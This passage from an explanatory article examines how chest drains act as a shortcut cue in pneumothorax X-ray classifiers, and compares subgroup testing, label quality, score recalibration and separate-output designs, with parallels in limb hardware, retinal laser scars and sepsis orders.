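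Part of this sorting could be automated. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to extract labels for tubes from Mayo Clinic radiology reports. They prompted it to list each chest tube separately and to count a tube as incorrectly placed if the report describes it as kinked or out of position, or if there is a pneumothorax or effusion on the tube's side that is at least moderate in size or has grown. That is close to a definition of a failing drain, although a correctly placed tube could meet it soon after insertion, before the air has drained. The labels for all types of tube agreed well with a manual check of 115 samples, with an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 0.94. But reports often leave out details of a tube's position, as Ilse and colleagues note, and GPT-4o cannot extract details that are missing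 from the report.

Finer groups are also smaller. The invented hospital has only 20 drained patients who need action. If a model found 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 53% to 89%. Collecting 200 such cases would take 100,000 films, nearly as many as ChestX-ray14 contains. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) address this problem by examining one attribute at a time instead of every combination, and by leaving very small groups out of the search for the worst-performing group. This makes the estimates steadier, but leaving out small groups could exclude failing drains, which are rare and urgent.

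The groups can also overlap. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) points out that the standard method assigns each example to exactly one group and cannot represent uncertainty about which group that is. A patient with a blocked drain on the right and a new pneumothorax on the left belongs in two of the groups above. Labelling each side of the chest separately would solve this, but the large public datasets usually have one pneumothorax label per film.

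### A sex gap that came from drains

The choice of groups can change the explanation for a fault as well as its size. Researchers had repeatedly found that chest X-ray classifiers performed differently for men and women, even when trained on equal numbers of each. One team tested whether breast shadows caused this gap and concluded that they did not. *Slicing Through Bias* traced much of the gap for pneumothorax to chest drains.

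The team first trained one classifier on ChestX-ray14 and another on CheXpert, clustered the films by each network's internal features, and compared the best-predicted clusters with the worst-predicted ones. Drains were unevenly spread across the clusters. The team reports more drains than average in the badly predicted positive clusters and fewer in the badly predicted negative ones, which is the reverse of what a drain shortcut would produce and may be a slip in the wording. A direct check gave a clearer result. The classifiers consistently gave higher scores to films with drains, for both sexes and whether or not the film had a pneumothorax label.

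Among the annotated CheXpert films without a pneumothorax, drains were also more common in men, appearing in 23.0% of men's films and 14.7% of women's. Among films with a pneumothorax, the shares were almost equal. The AUROC on CheXpert differed significantly between the sexes, but the difference was no longer significant when the team equalised the drain rates in the test set. This is good evidence that drains caused much of the gap, though some gap may have remained, and the researchers acknowledge that differences in other diseases could contribute.

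In ChestX-ray14, the difference was among the positive films, where 49.5% of men's and 42.8% of women's showed a drain. A classifier that raises its score for drains should therefore tend to do worse on men in CheXpert, where men's extra drains are on negative films, and better on men in ChestX-ray14, where they are on positive films. Under the undrained target, every drained film is negative, so the same classifier could look worse for men in both datasets, and the apparent sex bias in ChestX-ray14 would then reverse only because the target changed.

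A developer who saw only the sex gap would probably try to balance the sexes. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested that approach in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, using a set-up modelled on *Slicing Through Bias*. In their chest X-ray task, the label was pleural effusion and the spurious attribute was a pacemaker. The attribute matched the label in 95% of training cases for one sex and 80% for the other, but the two were not linked in the test data. They built similar tasks from handwritten digits, photographs of faces and online comments, and applied four correction methods to each.

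Correcting by the equivalent of sex made test-set performance worse than no correction in 10 of 16 experiments. The table gives accuracy for the sex (or equivalent group) that did worse, averaged over the four tasks and two methods that reweight the training data.

| Groups used for correction | Accuracy for the worse-off sex or equivalent |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.705 |
| Sex | 0.694 |
| Spurious attribute and label | 0.779 |
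| Spurious attribute, label and sex | 0.792 |

The two sexes were already equally common in the training data, so balancing them did not weaken the link between pacemaker and disease. Weighting by pacemaker and disease did weaken that link, which had caused the sex gap. Splitting the groups further at random made no significant difference, so finer groups need not harm training if each still has enough cases. However, the test sets contained every combination in equal numbers, which assumes that the attribute should not affect the answer. For drains, that assumption fits only the presence target.

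Sex may also be linked to the reason for a drain. In Şancı and colleagues' hospital, the thoracic surgeons' patients often had fluid and 34.2% were women, whereas the emergency team's patients mostly had a pneumothorax and 14.3% were women. Equalising the overall drain rate between men and women, as *Slicing Through Bias* did, could still leave them with drains placed for different reasons.

Developers can also use an algorithm to find groups. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) divided chest films into 15 clusters to test a classifier for an enlarged heart. Accuracy was near 90% in most clusters but below 60% in some. Grouping the films by any of the 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex or other diseases, did not reveal a group with accuracy that low. The clusters did not match those attributes well, so a person would have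 to inspect the films in a cluster to find out what they had in common. This kind of search also needs a target before it can count errors. At the invented hospital, a perfect presence detector would have very high accuracy on a cluster of films showing working drains with some air left if it were scored against the presence target, but very low accuracy if it were scored against the action target.

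### How reliable are the drain labels?

All these comparisons depend on knowing which films show a drain. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* fine-tuned a network to recognise drains in CheXpert, using the student-made labels from *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, which leave out films the students could not agree on. The network's AUROC was 0.84, with a margin of error of about 0.10 either way because the test set had only 60 films.

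The team reduced these errors by keeping only films with drain scores below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of the validation films. The remaining labels are probably much better than an AUROC of 0.84 suggests, but the films are no longer typical, since faint, partly hidden or unusual tubes are likely to have been removed. The final CheXpert test set had 100 films, 25 in each of the four groups. The study's main result was that recalibrating the scores between groups raised the AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73 on undrained positives and drained negatives. Because of how the films were selected, this result applies best to clear cases.

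Drains can be easier to recognise than this. Graf and colleagues tested a classifier on 2,977 films annotated by radiologists and measured an AUROC of 0.977 for standard chest tubes and 0.987 for pigtail catheters, which are thinner drains with a curled end.

The public data are particularly weak on films without a pneumothorax, because NEATX, the set of drain labels by Cheplygina and colleagues, leaves them out. The detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* found every drain in a test portion of NEATX and classified 97.1% of the films correctly. The team set a low threshold to miss as few drains as possible, then applied the detector to all of ChestX-ray14 and to films from other hospitals. Its accuracy on films without a pneumothorax, which are the great majority, is unknown.

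Even a small error rate matters there. Suppose a detector finds every drain in the invented hospital but also marks 5% of the undrained films as drained. Among the films without a pneumothorax, it would add 445 undrained films to the 600 drained ones, so 43% of the "drain, no pneumothorax" group would have no drain. A classifier that raised false alarms on films with drains would then look much better than it is.

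The labels that Pedersen and colleagues used may have this problem. In their test set, 13.9% of the films marked as drained and 7.3% of those marked as undrained were positive for pneumothorax, so it appeared less than twice as common in films with drains. If 11% of the negative films had drains, as in the SIIM-ACR sample, instead of the 46% that the labels imply, about 40% of drained films and 4.6% of undrained films would be positive. The two samples are not directly comparable, but the calculation shows how wrongly marking films as drained can make a strong cue look weak.

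Some drains are also missing from the labels. Pedersen and colleagues print five images that stood out during a manual check. Three show unlabelled drains, all on films without a pneumothorax, and the other two are a blank grey picture and a skull X-ray from a different dataset. Because these images were picked for standing out, they don't give an estimate of the error rate.

Missed drains are a bigger problem under the undrained target, because they can make the label itself wrong. Under the presence target, they only put films in the wrong group. If annotators in the invented hospital missed one drain in ten, 40 drained pneumothoraces would join the 100 undrained ones as positives under the undrained target, and 29% of the positive labels would be false. Under the action target, clinicians who read the patient's record would usually know about the drain, so an error in the drain label would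 affect only the grouping.

Statistical methods can allow for such errors if someone knows roughly how common they are. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) shows that a model can meet a requirement in the recorded groups and still fail it in the true ones. It sets an upper limit on the share of each true group that the labels get wrong, and then requires the model to meet the requirement for every possible group within that limit. NEATX could not provide that limit for drained negatives.

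Alloula and colleagues found that two of their methods worked well when up to 10% of the group labels were wrong, and still beat ordinary training when more were. But the errors they tested were random, while errors in drain labels probably cluster on faint tubes and on wires that look like tubes, and a classifier may find the same films difficult. They also added errors only to the training labels, whereas errors in test labels distort the measurement itself. Cheplygina and colleagues make a similar distinction about NEATX. They recommend non-expert labels for help in training, but warn against using them to claim that one algorithm is better than another.

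## What is lost when a model is made to ignore the drain?

A developer who regards the drain as a spurious cue usually tries to train a classifier that gives a chest X-ray the same score with or without the drain. The objection is that a drain is real evidence about the patient, so a model that ignores it discards information a radiologist would use.

### What a drain tells the reader

A pneumothorax is more likely on a film that shows a drain. In the invented hospital with 10,000 films, 5% of all films show a pneumothorax, but 40% of those with a drain do. The same pattern appears in real data. In an early version of *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, a drain detector flagged a drain on 59.9% of the SIIM-ACR training films with a pneumothorax and 10.2% of those without. Sorting the test films only by whether they had a drain gave an AUROC of 0.746 for pneumothorax.

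The drain also tells a radiologist which side to check for remaining air, since any air left after treatment is most likely on the side with the tube. And it changes what the radiologist is checking, from whether the lung has collapsed to whether it has re-expanded and the tube is in the right place.

Kina and Petersen make a more general version of the objection in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. Most methods for removing a shortcut change the network's internal features so that they no longer reveal the cue. "Entirely discarding shortcut-correlated information" in this way can make the network worse at its main task. Kina and Petersen call the drain itself a treatment artifact "rather than a diagnostic feature", and their concern is the other information that is lost with it.

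That worry is justified, because the air around the lung is correlated with the drain. In the invented hospital, 80% of the films with a pneumothorax have a drain, compared with 6% of those without. Someone who knew only whether a film showed air could guess fairly well whether it showed a drain, so features that reveal nothing about the drain cannot reveal the air either. Developers can avoid this by balancing the training films so that drains are equally common with and without a pneumothorax, or by hiding the drain only among films with the same label.

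*Beyond Distribution Shift* roughly measures how much drains help a network by comparing two sets of ChestX-ray14 films with the same healthy patients. Every positive film had a drain in one set, and none did in the other. The network's average remaining uncertainty about the label was about half as large with drains (0.117) as without (0.232). It also settled on its answer earlier, after an average of 53 layers instead of 75. Wrong labels probably account for some of the difference, since they are more common on undrained films in this dataset. The team sees the extra information as the problem, because it can lead the network to learn the drain instead of the lung.

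### Why the information may be worth little

Clinicians can see the drain, and a colleague placed it, so a score that is high because of the drain gives them no new information. It can also mislead them if they count the same evidence twice. Suppose a model at the invented hospital responds only to drains. A doctor knows that 40% of drained films show a pneumothorax and treats the model's high score as separate evidence. A drain multiplies the odds of a pneumothorax by about 12.7 at this hospital, so counting it a second time raises the doctor's estimate from 40% to 89%.

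This reply is weaker when software acts on a score before anyone has seen the film, for example to sort a radiologist's queue. A higher score would move the film up the queue, even though a drain is often a reason for the film to wait.

Among films with a drain, the share with a pneumothorax also varies between hospitals, as it did between Hospitals A and B. This is a good argument against giving the drain a fixed weight in a model, but a hospital that knew its own figure could still use that figure.

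Finally, a high score may only repeat an earlier diagnosis. If the score depends on the drain, its agreement with the doctor who inserted the drain is not independent evidence of a pneumothorax. The score will also be high if the doctor's diagnosis was wrong, or if the drain was for fluid and nobody ever diagnosed a pneumothorax.

These replies largely answer the claim that the drain should raise the score, but not the claims that it marks a side and changes the question. A single pneumothorax score can't convey that information, though. Raising it from 0.24 to 0.80 does not show which lung to inspect or that the patient is already being treated. To keep this information, a system has to report the drain separately.

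### Resetting both groups to the same prevalence

Kina and Petersen propose a way to remove the drain's influence on the score without erasing the drain from the network. They start from the fact that a model calibrated within a group must give that group an average score equal to its prevalence. At the invented hospital, a model calibrated for both groups must average 0.40 on drained films and 0.011 on undrained films. Earlier theoretical work found that ordinary training tends to produce this kind of calibration even when it isn't an explicit goal. The model therefore learns each group's prevalence, and a drained film starts with a much higher score before the lung's appearance affects it.

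On this view, a shortcut is a calibration problem. The model has learned how common the disease is among patients with and without drains, and those rates will not hold elsewhere, so its scores will be too high for films with a drain and too low for films without one. But its scores are correct at the hospital that supplied the training films. Kina and Petersen plot the miscalibration on a test set they balanced so that half of each group was positive.

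Their remedy is to convert every score to what it would have been if both groups had the same prevalence. If *r* is the original score, *p* the prevalence in the film's group and *c* the common prevalence, then

new score = (*c*/*p*)*r* ÷ [(*c*/*p*)*r* + ((1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*))(1 − *r*)]

The formula is easier to follow in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 (0.80 ÷ 0.20). The formula divides these odds by the odds for the whole group, which leaves the part of the score that comes from the rest of the film. It then multiplies the result by the odds for the common prevalence. The table shows this calculation for two films from the invented hospital, with a common prevalence of 0.05.

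| | Drained film | Undrained film |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original score | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Odds from that score | 4.0 | 0.053 |
| Prevalence in the group | 40% | 1.1% |
| Odds for the group as a whole | 0.67 | 0.011 |
| Factor contributed by the rest of the film | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| New score | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Almost all of the gap between the original scores of 0.80 and 0.05 came from the difference in prevalence. Apart from the drain, the two films contain similar evidence, which multiplies the odds by 6.0 in the first case and 4.7 in the second.

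The choice of common prevalence does not affect the order of the films. With 0.50 instead of 0.05, the new scores would be 0.86 and 0.82.

### Why the new scores are not probabilities

If the original model was well calibrated, 80 of every 100 drained films that it scored 0.80 show a pneumothorax, as do five of every 100 undrained films that it scored 0.05. After the reset, those drained films have a score of 0.24 and the undrained films have a score of 0.20. Anyone at the invented hospital who read the new scores as probabilities would badly underestimate the risk for the patient with a drain and overestimate it for the patient without one.

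The reset can also rank films in the wrong order for that hospital. An undrained film with an original score of 0.07 would rise to 0.26 and rank above the drained film at 0.24, although its real chance of showing a pneumothorax is 7%, compared with 80% for the drained film.

The new scores would be true probabilities in an imaginary hospital where 5% of drained films and 5% of undrained films showed a pneumothorax. Within each group, films with a pneumothorax would also have to look the same as they did before, and so would films without one. This condition might fail if, for example, the hospital reached 5% by taking more films of lungs that had just re-expanded.

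The same formula can turn a new score back into a real probability. At a hospital where 10% of drained films show a pneumothorax, the drained film's score of 0.24 becomes a probability of 0.40. The reset separates the evidence in the film from the rate of disease among patients with drains, and a hospital can supply its own rate. This partly answers the complaint that the link between drains and disease varies from place to place.

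### How well the reset worked

Kina and Petersen tested the method on CheXpert. They trained a DenseNet-121, a common type of image network, on 2,307 films in which 75% of the positives had a drain. They then fitted a separate correction curve for each group, using validation films weighted so that positives and negatives counted equally. This has the same effect as the formula and also corrects other calibration errors. They repeated each experiment ten times. They also tested two foundation models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, leaving the main network unchanged and training only a small classifier on top.

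In the "aligned" half of the balanced 100-film test set, positives had drains and negatives did not, so a model that relied only on drains would classify every film correctly. The "misaligned" half reversed this, so the same model would get every film wrong.

| Network | Aligned AUROC, before and after | Misaligned AUROC, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.73 |
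| MedSigLIP | 0.89 → 0.76 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.64 → 0.89 |

Each AUROC was computed from only 25 positives and 25 negatives, so a value of 0.73 has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way. The rise from 0.23 to 0.73 is far too large to be due to chance. But an older method, which trains the network to hide the drain, scored 0.69 on the aligned films and 0.68 on the misaligned ones, and these scores are too close to 0.73 to show which method is better on a test set this small.

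Kina and Petersen conclude that the network's internal features still contained signs of disease and that the final classification step was mostly at fault. The correction uses only the finished score and the drain status, so their result supports the stronger conclusion that the score itself contained the information about the lung, hidden by the large difference between the groups.

The reset cannot make the model better at finding a pneumothorax among undrained patients, because each curve shifts the scores in its group without changing their order. If the model ranked an undrained pneumothorax below a healthy undrained film before the reset, it will still do so afterwards. Only the ranking of drained films relative to undrained ones can change.

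After the reset, both foundation models did better on the misaligned films than on the aligned ones, as if the correction had lowered the scores of drained films too far. The paper does not explain this, but one possibility is that the air on drained films is harder to recognise when the model ignores the drain. There was a hint of this in Li and colleagues' outlining experiment, where the models outlined small pneumothoraces slightly less accurately on drained films.

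The method lowers the aligned AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73, which would be a large loss in an ordinary hospital. At the invented hospital, 75% of the pairs of one positive and one negative film are aligned and only 1.3% are misaligned. If the DenseNet's results carried over, its overall AUROC there, the score usually reported, would fall by about 0.19, and the correction would look like a serious mistake.

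Making a model ignore the drain mainly reduces its ability to rank treated patients with a pneumothorax above healthy patients without a drain, which a drain detector could do almost as well. The model's ability to compare one undrained patient with another, which matters for finding new cases, is unchanged.

### When the drain status is wrong

The reset removes the drain's effect on the score by applying one correction to films with a drain and another to films without. Somebody must therefore record whether each new film shows a drain, or a detector must check for one.

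The correction depends on detecting drains accurately. If a detector misses the drain on the film with an original score of 0.80, the formula treats the film as undrained and raises the score to 0.95 when it should lower it to 0.24. Detecting a drain that isn't there is more dangerous, because it can hide a likely untreated pneumothorax. If an undrained film has an original score of 0.50, which is very high for its group, the correct new score is 0.82, but a detector that mistakes a wire for a drain causes the formula to lower it to 0.07.

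Kina and Petersen also propose a method that avoids this problem. During training, it penalizes the model for giving films with and without drains different average scores within each class. It needs drain labels only for training. With MedImageInsight it reached 0.77 on the aligned films and 0.89 on the misaligned ones, slightly better than the reset. On SIIM-ACR, where the drain labels came from an earlier study, the reset did better. Combining the two methods usually made the results slightly worse, and Kina and Petersen don't explain why.

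### A classifier built to ignore drains

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* describes a clinician's request, in ordinary language, for a pneumothorax classifier that did not depend on drains. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a coding agent, wrote the program, trained a network and tried up to 30 rounds of changes, keeping a change only if it improved a preset measure on validation films. It had no access to the test films while it worked.

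The team used a partial correlation to measure the classifier's dependence on drains. They took the classifier's pneumothorax score and a drain detector's score for each film, removed the part of each score that the true label could explain, and correlated what was left. A value near 0 means that films with drains do not tend to score higher than other films with the same label. The request reduced this correlation from 0.53 to 0.07, so the shared variation fell from 28% to less than 1%.

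Retraining also reduced the share of false alarms that came from drained films from 40% to 19%. The expected share would be 16% if drains played no role. Before retraining, a drained film without a pneumothorax was about 3.5 times as likely to cause a false alarm as an undrained one, and afterwards it was about 1.2 times as likely. Retraining also improved the ranking among undrained patients, which resetting the finished scores cannot do. The AUROC on undrained films rose in every cohort the team tested.

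In an early version of the study, which used SIIM-ACR as its main dataset, the agent balanced the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax in each batch of training films. It then added gradient reversal, in which a second output learns to predict the drain while training pushes the shared network to make that output fail. A weak setting had little effect, and a strong one made training unstable.

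In that version, the partial correlation fell only from 0.48 to 0.26. This may be partly because the agent kept changes that raised the overall AUROC on validation films. A drain still predicted the label in those films, so a model could score higher by continuing to use it.

### Did the model get worse on drained films?

The finished classifier detected 55% of the pneumothoraces on drained films and 68% of those on undrained films. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* does not report the earlier sensitivity for drained films, but its other figures show that it was much higher.

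Overall sensitivity was about 60%, which implies that about 62 of every 100 pneumothoraces had a drain. Before the change, 84% of the pneumothoraces the model missed had no drain. Even if it missed all 38 undrained cases, it missed only about 7 drained ones (38 × 16 ÷ 84), so it detected at least 55 of the 62, or 88%. Rounding in the published figures could lower that minimum by a few points. If both sets of figures come from the same test films, sensitivity on drained films fell from above 80% to 55%.

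This is the clearest measure of what a model can lose when it stops using the drain, but some of the fall may be an improvement. In ChestX-ray14, the dataset the team used, a film can be labelled positive even though the lung has fully re-expanded. A model that ignores drains should call those films negative, because they show no air around the lung. The choice of threshold could also matter, since raising it lowers sensitivity regardless of drains. To find out how many real pneumothoraces the new model misses, radiologists would have to reread the drained films on which it changed its answer.

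A sensitivity of 55% in patients with a failing drain is poor. The earlier model would have flagged more of these patients, but largely because it tended to flag films that showed a drain. Its alerts would not have helped staff tell a blocked drain from a working one.

### Three ways to handle the drain

A developer can erase the drain from the network's features, adjust the score for it, or report the drain and the pneumothorax as separate outputs. The table applies each design to the two films from the worked example.

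| Design | Drained film, originally 0.80 | Undrained film, originally 0.05 | Drain status for new films | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erase | 0.24 at best | 0.20 at best | Not needed | Signs of disease may go too |
| Adjust | 0.24 | 0.20 | Needed | A wrong drain status can reverse the result |
| Report both | 0.24, drain present | 0.20, no drain | The model supplies it | The pneumothorax output may still use the drain |

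The last design, a network with one output for drains and another for pneumothorax, can still use the drain to predict both. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested what to add to such a network to prevent this. In one task, the network detected pleural effusion on CheXpert films, with the patient's sex as the misleading cue. They chose training films so that sex matched the label in 95% of cases. Their network summarised each film in four numbers, two for predicting the disease and two for predicting sex.

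They then tested the network on the dataset's own test films and on a set in which the link between sex and disease was reversed. They also measured how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the part of the network meant for disease, with 50% being chance.

| Training method | AUROC, original test films | AUROC, link reversed | Sex guessed from the disease part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
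| Separate outputs only | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Erasing sex by gradient reversal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Separate outputs, balanced training films | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| The same, with a penalty for overlap between the parts | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

Separate outputs alone were not enough, and the network's AUROC fell below chance when the link between sex and disease was reversed. Balancing the training films fixed most of this. Adding a penalty for statistical dependence between the two parts of the network barely changed the AUROC, but it left almost no information about sex in the disease part. The other part could still identify sex with 86% accuracy, so the network had moved the cue out of the disease score without losing it. Gradient reversal did worse than balancing and left much of the cue in place. Combining it with balanced films raised the AUROC under the reversed link to 0.72.

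The comparison between sex and a drain is limited because a pneumothorax is often the reason for a drain, whereas a pleural effusion does not change a patient's sex. Removing information about sex from the disease score did not reduce performance on the original test films, but removing information about the drain will usually lower the overall AUROC in a hospital where drained patients often have a pneumothorax. Müller and Berens note that a network can switch to another cue when the first is removed. On drained films, that might be other tubes or signs that the patient is lying in bed.

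Even so, separate outputs have the strongest case of the three designs, provided the developer also balances the training films or otherwise checks that the pneumothorax score does not depend on the drain. They keep the information that still matters after the replies, because the reader learns that a drain is present and, if the model also locates it, on which side. A hospital that wants a probability can combine the two outputs using its own prevalence. Mistakes about the drain are also easier to catch, because a radiologist can check "drain present" against the film, whereas an adjusted score of 0.07 does not show what went wrong.

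The pneumothorax and drain outputs can also serve more than one target. The pneumothorax output alone is enough for the presence target. For the undrained target, the system can exclude every film on which it detects a drain. The two outputs together are not enough for the action target, because a working drain and a blocked one can both produce "pneumothorax, drain present".

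## Do other traces of treatment raise the same question?

A model can learn from the metal plates that surgeons use to fix broken bones, or from the scars that laser treatment leaves on the retina, just as it can from a chest drain. Whether that is a fault depends on when the trace of treatment appears and whether the patient still needs help by then.

### Metal hardware in limb X-rays

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* also tested a network on MURA, a public collection of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The team trained the network on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. The AUROC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for films with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease (wear in the joints).

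The high score for hardware is not evidence of a shortcut. A limb with a metal plate is abnormal, so a network that reacts to bright metal and ignores the bone still gives the right answer. Hardware also did little to inflate the overall score, since it appears in only 11% of the abnormal films and the AUROC would still be about 0.90 without those films.

The labels are less consistent. A radiologist who reviewed the films found that 15% of those with hardware had been labelled "normal", compared with 8% of those with fractures and 40% of those with degenerative disease. *Hidden Stratification* suggests that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their routine work. A plate from an old operation could be such a finding, in which case some labellers were judging whether anything new was wrong.

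If a hospital wants to find new injuries, an image of a healed fracture with a plate should be labeled negative. A network trained on the label "abnormal" would flag nearly every such patient. But if the hospital wants to know whether the plate has come loose or broken, the network has to find the plate first.

A metal plate may stay in for life, although the patient usually needs no further treatment once the bone has healed. A plate on a film therefore doesn't show whether the surgery took place last week or twenty years ago. A drain normally comes out within days or weeks, so its presence at least shows that treatment is still going on.

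### Laser scars in treated eyes

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. In its proliferative stage, fragile new vessels grow and may bleed. A common treatment is panretinal photocoagulation, in which a doctor makes many small laser burns across the outer retina. The burns leave scars that show on photographs of the eye.

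Laser scars can be the only remaining sign of how serious the disease was. Lin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The SUSTech-SYSU dataset for automated exudate detection and diabetic retinopathy grading*, put 68 of their 588 photographs of diabetic retinopathy into a separate category because they showed laser marks. Some lesions disappear after laser treatment, and the paper shows two eyes that look moderately diseased although the patients originally had severe or proliferative disease. The team also published grades from standard scales for all 68 photographs, so users of the dataset can choose how to handle them.

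Other datasets count laser scars as part of the disease grade. *Predicting Risk of Developing Diabetic Retinopathy using Deep Learning* (2020) describes the grading rules of EyePACS, a US screening network. Panretinal laser scars count as proliferative disease, and scars from focal laser treatment, which covers a smaller area, count as moderate disease. A network that learns to link scars with the top grade is then correct according to its labels. The network in *DR|GRADUATE* (2019), trained on about 35,000 photographs from a public competition, learned this link. The researchers would rather remove treated eyes from the data or grade them by the lesions that are still visible. The second option is equivalent to the presence target for pneumothorax.

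Screening programmes need a different answer because they decide who should see a doctor. Under the NHS's *grading definitions for referable disease*, updated in December 2025, graders in England must record laser scars separately from the disease. The definitions also divide proliferative retinopathy into R3A (active) and R3S (stable after treatment). An R3S eye must have laser scars and look stable compared with reference images taken around the time the hospital discharged the patient. New bleeding or active new vessels put the eye back in R3A, which means an urgent referral. Graders must also refer the patient if they are in doubt.

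The scars alone therefore do not determine the grade. Under the accompanying *Features-based grading outcomes guidance*, a treated eye with stable scar tissue in front of the retina is graded R3S, but new scar tissue makes it R3A. A classifier given only one photograph cannot distinguish old tissue from new, just as a classifier given only one X-ray cannot detect whether the air around a drained lung has increased.

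Canada and Scotland also separate treated eyes from active disease. *MAPLES-DR* (2024) regraded an older set of photographs under Canadian guidelines, which have one grade for proliferative disease and another for stable treated disease, each with a recommended course of action. NHS Scotland (2025) has a grade for treated, inactive disease, and patients with this grade return for screening in 12 months. The listed feature is "new vessels with evidence of laser treatment". Taken literally, this would change an urgent referral to a routine appointment if the eye has laser scars, much as a drain cancels an alert under the undrained target. The English rule is closer to an action target because it also requires the eye to be stable.

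Laser treatment for diabetic retinopathy can remove the need for urgent action for years, but the disease may become active again. The laser scars are legitimate evidence when a model has to separate stable treated eyes from active ones, and *Segmentation of Laser Marks of Diabetic Retinopathy in the Fundus Photographs* describes a network that outlines the scars to help make this distinction.

A manufacturer can also avoid the problem by excluding treated patients. LumineticsCore is an automated system that checks photographs for diabetic retinopathy. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* restrict it to adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and exclude anyone who has had laser treatment of the retina. Laser scars can't cause errors if the system is never used on treated eyes, but this depends on clinics knowing each patient's history.

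### Orders and tests in sepsis prediction

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many hospitals run software that searches health records for early signs of it. The records also list what clinicians have done, such as ordering antibiotics, a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) or a lactate measurement (a blood test that helps show how ill the patient is). A model can therefore give a patient a high score because a doctor already suspects sepsis.

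Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses antibiotics as an input. They used records from 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

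| Predictions included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any order for antibiotics, fluids, cultures or lactate | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), co-author Donna Tjandra explains that data from after such an order can make a model look strong without reflecting what would help clinicians.

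The lack of orders probably explains only part of the Epic model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because a model also has less information earlier in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so the orders themselves may account for only about 0.06.

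Each patient was scored by their highest prediction, which may also have raised the scores of patients without sepsis relative to those with it and would help explain an AUROC below chance. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, whereas those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours and so could have many more predictions.

The second version of the model, released in 2022, performed much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 before patients met the criteria, and between 0.80 and 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. When the model correctly flagged a patient, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the health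 system. For the first version, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found a median warning of 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis in two emergency departments in 2023.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version in another health system without showing clinicians its scores. Using the sepsis definition the model was trained on, they found an AUROC of 0.89. It did not fall when they used only predictions from before the first culture or antibiotic order, but it was 0.75 before the first lactate order. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result.

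But the lactate result may partly reflect a change in the patients being compared. A second measure, which summarises how many flagged patients really have sepsis, rose from 0.24 to 0.38, and it tends to rise when sepsis is more common among the patients analysed.

Even the good results do not show that the model finds sepsis doctors would otherwise miss, because treatment is also part of the label. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria used in both 2026 studies, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out patients with sepsis who never received treatment. An earlier cut-off removes the orders from the model's inputs, but the label still depends on them. This is like a dataset that counts patients as having a pneumothorax only if they later received a drain.

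The label can also come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset of sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3. A model could therefore predict the label several hours ahead and still be too late to inform the decision to treat.

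An alert that a patient may have sepsis is mostly unnecessary once the patient is on antibiotics. The patient still needs care, since someone with sepsis can get worse after the first dose. Antibiotic orders are legitimate evidence if the goal is to count a hospital's sepsis cases or to predict which treated patients will deteriorate.

Traces of treatment are easier to remove from health records than from X-rays, because each order in a record has a time attached and researchers can discard everything after it. For X-rays, they could instead use a dataset that keeps each patient's films in chronological order, such as CANDID-PTX, and test a model only on films taken before the drain was inserted.

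### Pacemakers and heart disease

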